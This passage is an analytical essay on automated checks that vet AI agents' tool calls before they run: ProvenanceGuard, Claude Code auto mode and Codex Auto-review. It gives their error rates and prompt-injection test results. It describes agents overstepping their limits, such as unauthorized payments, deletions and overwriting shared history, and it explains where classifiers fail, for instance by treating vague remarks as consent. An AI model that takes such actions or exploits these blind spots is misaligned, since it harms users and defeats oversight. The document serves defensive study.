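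The card doesn't define the scores. If they measure how often the model asked when it should have, Sol went ahead without asking in 2 per cent of financial transactions and 7 per cent of general cases. The differences between models are small and may be noise, since the card doesn't give the number of test cases. It's also unclear whether a model loses points for asking needlessly. If it doesn't, a model could score 1.00 by asking about everything, which would exhaust the user.

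Two failures in 100 would be too many for software that guards payments. If a model decides for itself when to ask permission, the mistake that leads it to a bad action can also stop it from asking. For example, a model that mistakes a real purchase for a harmless test may not ask the user to confirm it. A payment service that refuses any order without the user's recorded approval would still block the purchase.

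The user's attention matters more than getting the model to ask about every bad payment. If the model asks about 98 per cent of bad payments and users refuse 13.6 per cent of those they see, together they stop 13.3 per cent of bad payments. A model that always asked would raise this only to 13.6 per cent, while doubling the share that users refuse would raise it to 26.7 per cent. People probably read a request to spend $245 more closely than the fiftieth request to run a command, but nobody has measured by how much.

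OpenAI advises people who use GPT-5.6 for programming to supervise its work, particularly on long tasks. But in Anthropic's experiment, people stopped the fewest dangerous commands in the longest sessions.

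## Checking an action automatically before it runs

Software can check a tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs, and it checks the fiftieth call of a session the same way as the first. Fixed rules, such as a spending limit, can handle some of these checks. But they cannot determine whether an unusual action fits a request that nobody anticipated, so some developers use a second language model to judge that.

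### What the check has to decide

She and colleagues define the task as a function:

guard(t, a, q, D, h) → Aligned or Misaligned

Here t is the tool the agent wants to call, a is the set of values for its parameters, and q is the user's request. D is the documentation of the available tools, and h is the history of earlier tool calls and their results. The function runs before each call. If it returns "Misaligned", the software blocks the call and can ask the user to confirm or clarify.

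These inputs omit the agent's long-term memory and any standing instructions, though a developer could add them. Without them, the function has no record that a user has told the agent to pay all parking fines under $50, so it would wrongly treat "handle this" as unclear.

ProvenanceGuard, the program She and colleagues built on this definition, is based on provenance analysis, in which engineers trace data back to its sources. An action counts as aligned only if the program can trace it to evidence in the request, the documentation or the history.

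### The $30 request

ProvenanceGuard checks the choice of tool, then the parameter values, then the interpretation of the request, and it blocks the call at the first failure. The condition for a justified choice of tool is:

ToolProven(t, q, D) holds if some document d in D and some subtask s satisfy SpecifiedBy(t, d) and ContributeTo(s, q) and RelevantTo(d, s)

A subtask is a piece of work small enough for one tool call. The documentation must describe the tool, the subtask must advance the user's request, and the tool's documented function must suit the subtask.

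Suppose the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent proposes to call money_transfer. The tool is documented and suits the subtask "send Daniel money", but that subtask doesn't advance what the user asked for. The subtask "ask Daniel for money" would, but money_transfer can't do it. Since no subtask both suits the tool and advances what the user asked for, the function returns "Misaligned" and the agent doesn't send the $30.

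If the agent picks the right tool but enters $300, the call fails at the parameter check because that number can't be derived from the request or the history. The program can accept a value that has to be calculated, such as $1,700 when the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. The program doesn't trace values that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, so an email with the right address and false contents can pass.

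For the interpretation check, a model looks for different actions that the context would support equally well. It doesn't receive the agent's proposed action, so it can't rationalise it. "Request $30 from Daniel" supports only one action unless the user knows two Daniels. "Handle this" supports several, and the program would block all of them until the user explained what they meant.

Taken literally, this last condition is too strict. If a user lets the agent buy any flight to Boston under $250, a 6 a.m. flight and an 11 a.m. flight both qualify. The agent could then never buy either, even though the user left the choice to it. A model will probably apply the condition less literally, but the formula has no term for the user's permission to let the agent choose.

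The working program also takes a shortcut by getting the subtask from the agent's own plan and checking whether the tool suits it. If the plan is to request $30 from Daniel, money_transfer fails the check. If the agent has misread the request and planned to send Daniel $30, the tool suits the plan and the call may pass. She and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken plan can make a wrong action look justified, but they accepted this because a check that made its own plan would be slower and might reject good actions that didn't fit that plan.

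### Where the three checks help

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a simpler method, which uses a single prompt to give a model the definitions of misalignment and have it judge the action. They ran both methods with 11 models on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench and WorkBench. They took only the Agent-SafetyBench cases in which the request left out necessary information. WorkBench supplies the correct sequence of actions for each task, so any departure that changes something counts as misaligned.

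| | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

She and her colleagues think the improvement was larger on Agent-SafetyBench because its cases contain exactly the gaps that the interpretation check looks for. WorkBench has a broader mix of errors, and results there depend more on the underlying model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, ProvenanceGuard missed 4.6 per cent of the misaligned runs on Agent-SafetyBench but 51.0 per cent on WorkBench. With GPT-5, it missed 2.6 and 7.4 per cent respectively.

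GPT-5 with only the single prompt missed even fewer misaligned WorkBench runs, 2.3 per cent, but it also stopped 45.2 per cent of the successful runs, compared with 13.2 per cent under ProvenanceGuard. A check that stops so many successful runs will also catch most misaligned ones, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

The false alarms are harder to measure. Agent-SafetyBench supplied only 34 aligned runs, too few to show whether 14.5 per cent is worse than 10.9. On WorkBench, a successful run may have started from an unclear request, so some of the stops may have been justified. Neither benchmark recorded the agents' plans, so the researchers had GPT-5 infer them from the actions. A plan inferred from an action tends to fit that action, which may have hidden some wrong choices of tool.

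ProvenanceGuard made 3.6 model calls per case on average, which together cost about one cent with the commercial models. It took 2.9 seconds with the fastest model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on a local machine. That delay and expense are tolerable for a bank transfer, but a programming agent that makes hundreds of calls in a session needs a faster, cheaper check with far fewer false alarms.

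### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check for that kind of work. Most actions don't go through it. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project folder without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review edits through version control. Actions that match a narrow rule written by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter, also skip the check. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run anything in Python, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from the check.

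Everything else goes to the classifier, the second model that replaces the user's approval. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, file operations beyond the project folder and the creation of helper agents.

In the original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes tool results, because they are where an attacker's instructions would usually appear. Without them, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name of a job in a list or made it up. Anthropic also tested a classifier that received everything, and it did worse at detecting overreach. One that received only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

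More than 20 default rules describe what to block, including irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. The classifier also has to determine what the user authorized. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. By that standard, Bird's question about moving up the gym's waiting list would not have authorized the agent to cancel a stranger's place.

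The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first answers yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If the filter flags a call, a second, slower stage receives the same information, and the model reasons about the action before giving a final answer.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed without getting around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

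Helper agents need an extra check because their instructions come from the main agent, not the user. If a classifier is applied only to the helper, those instructions look like a user's request and everything in them seems authorized. Auto mode checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and checks the helper's actions again when the helper returns its results.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. The classifier now receives the state of the user's Git repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent uploads code, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The classifier is also supposed to block every attempt to send secrets or code to an outside party, even if the user seems to have requested it.

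### Error rates, and what they mean for 1,000 calls

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Good calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Bad calls missed, from 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Bad calls missed, from 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls that reach the classifier, and two of them are bad. With both stages, the classifier blocks about four of the 998 good calls (0.4 per cent) and on average 1.7 of the two bad ones (83 per cent). About seven in ten of the blocked calls are therefore good, despite the low false-positive rate, because good calls are far more common than bad ones.

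In the same example, the fast filter alone would block about 85 good calls and 1.9 bad ones. The slower stage then lets through about 81 of those good calls and 0.2 of the bad ones, or roughly 390 good calls for each bad one. A false alarm usually means one more attempt for the agent, so letting these calls through makes sense if a bad call would lose an hour of work, but not if it would delete a live database.

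The 17 per cent figure is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. If two in every 1,000 calls are bad, the classifier would miss one bad call in every 5,600 calls at the lower rate and one in every 1,700 at the higher rate.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

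This kind of mistake is worrying because overreach often begins with a vague request. The classifier is least reliable when the user has said something relevant to the action but not enough to show whether they would allow it. An explicit instruction leaves the agent less to decide for itself, and an action unrelated to the request is easy to reject.

The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, found that about 10 per cent of its sessions included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But the same figure could arise with no bad calls, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

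Anthropic considers 17 per cent a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all prompts, but a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, Zvi similarly concludes that auto mode is not entirely safe but is safer than skipping permissions or approving actions without thought. Few people seem to review every action carefully, since the paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

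### Sessions with and without auto mode

In May and June 2026, Anthropic compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode.

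The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged for review, from accounts whose owners let the company use their data. This could distort the result if the system flags auto mode sessions more readily. For example, manual mode and auto mode might each have 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, 6 per cent of the flagged manual sessions would be seriously harmful, against 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes are equally dangerous.

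Users also chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or how often the grading model agreed with human graders. The result fits the experiment with the testers but is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted invented attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the unshared attacks that the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version would have caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement on unshared attacks shows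 that the classifier hadn't just learned Apollo's examples.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios, which they did not share with Anthropic, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

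| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, all permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much protection the classifier adds for them. It provides more evidence about OpenAI's check, Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds.

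Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions. It had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not tried them on any model in the table before. It tested mid-July versions of Claude Code and Codex, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Even with no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, attacks might still succeed in up to about 4 per cent of similar scenarios.

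Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks through malicious third-party software. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox and has to ask the user before doing anything the sandbox doesn't allow, such as using the network. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user, but the sandbox's limits stay the same.

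*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user.

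This arrangement saves effort, but the 99 per cent approval rate doesn't show that the approvals were right, because Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had already approved. If those users approved by habit, a reviewer that approves the same requests may only be repeating their mistakes.

OpenAI measured safety mostly on invented cases. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injection. The injection figure covers remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outsiders. It falls to 90.2 per cent when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to refuse. The reviewer missed 9.7 per cent of overeager actions, compared with 17 per cent for Anthropic's auto mode, but Anthropic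 used real cases, which may be harder to recognise.

The two companies also give their checks different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool results and the proposed action. It can also look things up without changing anything. It could therefore check whether a job's name came from a real list, which the classifier in auto mode's original design couldn't do. But it also reads text that an outsider may have written.

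When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. The user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse it again.

OpenAI has changed Auto-review several times. The reviewer originally ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, but by late August it ran on a model called codex-auto-review (Vaughan, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI also released safer default settings for models with strong hacking skills (Vaughan, 2026, *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*).

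Vaughan worries that an automated reviewer from the same family as the agent will be too lenient, because a study of code reviews found that reviewers made fewer comments on code from their own product. This evidence is indirect, since commenting on code is a different task from approving an action, and fewer comments may just mean fewer pointless ones. A direct test would have reviewers from several companies judge the same proposed actions.

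OpenAI describes Auto-review as a feature that someone has to turn on, which limits its effect. The GPT-5.6 file deletions most commonly happened when it was off, according to the OpenAI statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic, by contrast, announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. It left auto mode optional at first for Enterprise and API customers.

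### Whether a model can judge intent

Wang and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't make the final decision on whether an action matches the user's intent, partly because an attacker who can deceive the agent may also be able to deceive the model that checks it. They don't expect better models to solve this, because the agent and the checker would both still be language models.

Auto mode's design partly answers this objection. An instruction on a web page can reach the agent, but the classifier doesn't receive the page, so the attacker can't address the classifier directly. The classifier judges only whether the resulting action fits what the user said. Wang and colleagues accept that a model with restricted inputs may be reliable for narrow decisions, but doubt that it would be for open-ended ones. OpenAI's experience supports their caution, since its testers found cases in which Auto-review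 could be misled. The company doesn't expect such checks ever to give firm guarantees, and it doesn't offer Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

Their other main objection, that even a perfect model can't know a wish the user never stated, is harder to answer.

One reply is that a check can work without identifying what the user wants if it can detect that the request leaves this unclear and ask. When the user knows two Marias, ProvenanceGuard blocks the email to Maria without having to determine which one the user meant. Auto mode similarly treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. But this works only when the context shows that something is missing. A request for a flight doesn't indicate that the user would rather type in a departure city than have the agent read the phone's GPS, so Wang and colleagues are right about such preferences.

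Another reply is that users don't reliably apply what they know. The paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, while the classifier blocked most of them. This strongly supports using a model to detect danger, but it doesn't support letting a model decide matters of preference, because the experiment didn't test preferences.

Wang and colleagues want models to filter out the clear cases and leave the rest to people. They cite a research system, RTBAS, that stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost only 2 per cent of its usefulness. People are the weak point of this combination. In Yan's study, a model referred every extra action to the user, and users approved almost half of them.

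The survey of 21 systems that Wang and colleagues cited in support is also out of date. In those systems, no model made this decision alone. In auto mode and Auto-review, a command that the classifier approves runs without anyone having seen it. Both still return control to a person after repeated refusals, and auto mode applies the user's own rules first.

### Which mismatches each check can detect

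| Cause | ProvenanceGuard | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by an untrustworthy module | not built for it | yes, if the action is dangerous or doesn't fit the request | yes, if the action has to leave the sandbox |
| Model error | wrong tools, values without a source, requests with several readings | mainly destructive or far-reaching mistakes | the same, outside the sandbox |
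| Overreach | only if the action doesn't follow from the request | its main target | one of its main targets |
| Disagreement | only if the request visibly leaves a choice open | only if the user has stated the limit | only if the user has stated the limit |

Whether a check can catch the $245 fare depends on the information it receives. The airline's system reported that price, so ProvenanceGuard would find a source for it and probably let the payment through. The user approved $230 in a later message, so a check that receives only the original request and the history of tool calls would miss the approval. A classifier that receives all the user's messages, as auto mode's does, could compare the payment with the approved amount.

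All three checks are weaker against unwanted data use than against unwanted actions. ProvenanceGuard skips tools that only read, auto mode lets the agent read files without review, and Codex's sandbox allows broad reading, so none would normally stop an agent from opening a file of medical records it didn't need. Auto mode and Auto-review can still block an attempt to send the records to an outsider. If the agent sends them to a recipient the user trusts for another purpose, the check needs information about what that recipient may properly receive.

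The hardest errors to detect depend on the state of the computer, as with the 614 links to live files in an old test folder. Anthropic addresses one case by supplying the Git status before a destructive command, and OpenAI addresses another by checking the target of a deletion. For deletions in general, software that lists exactly which files a command will remove would probably prevent more accidents than a better judge.
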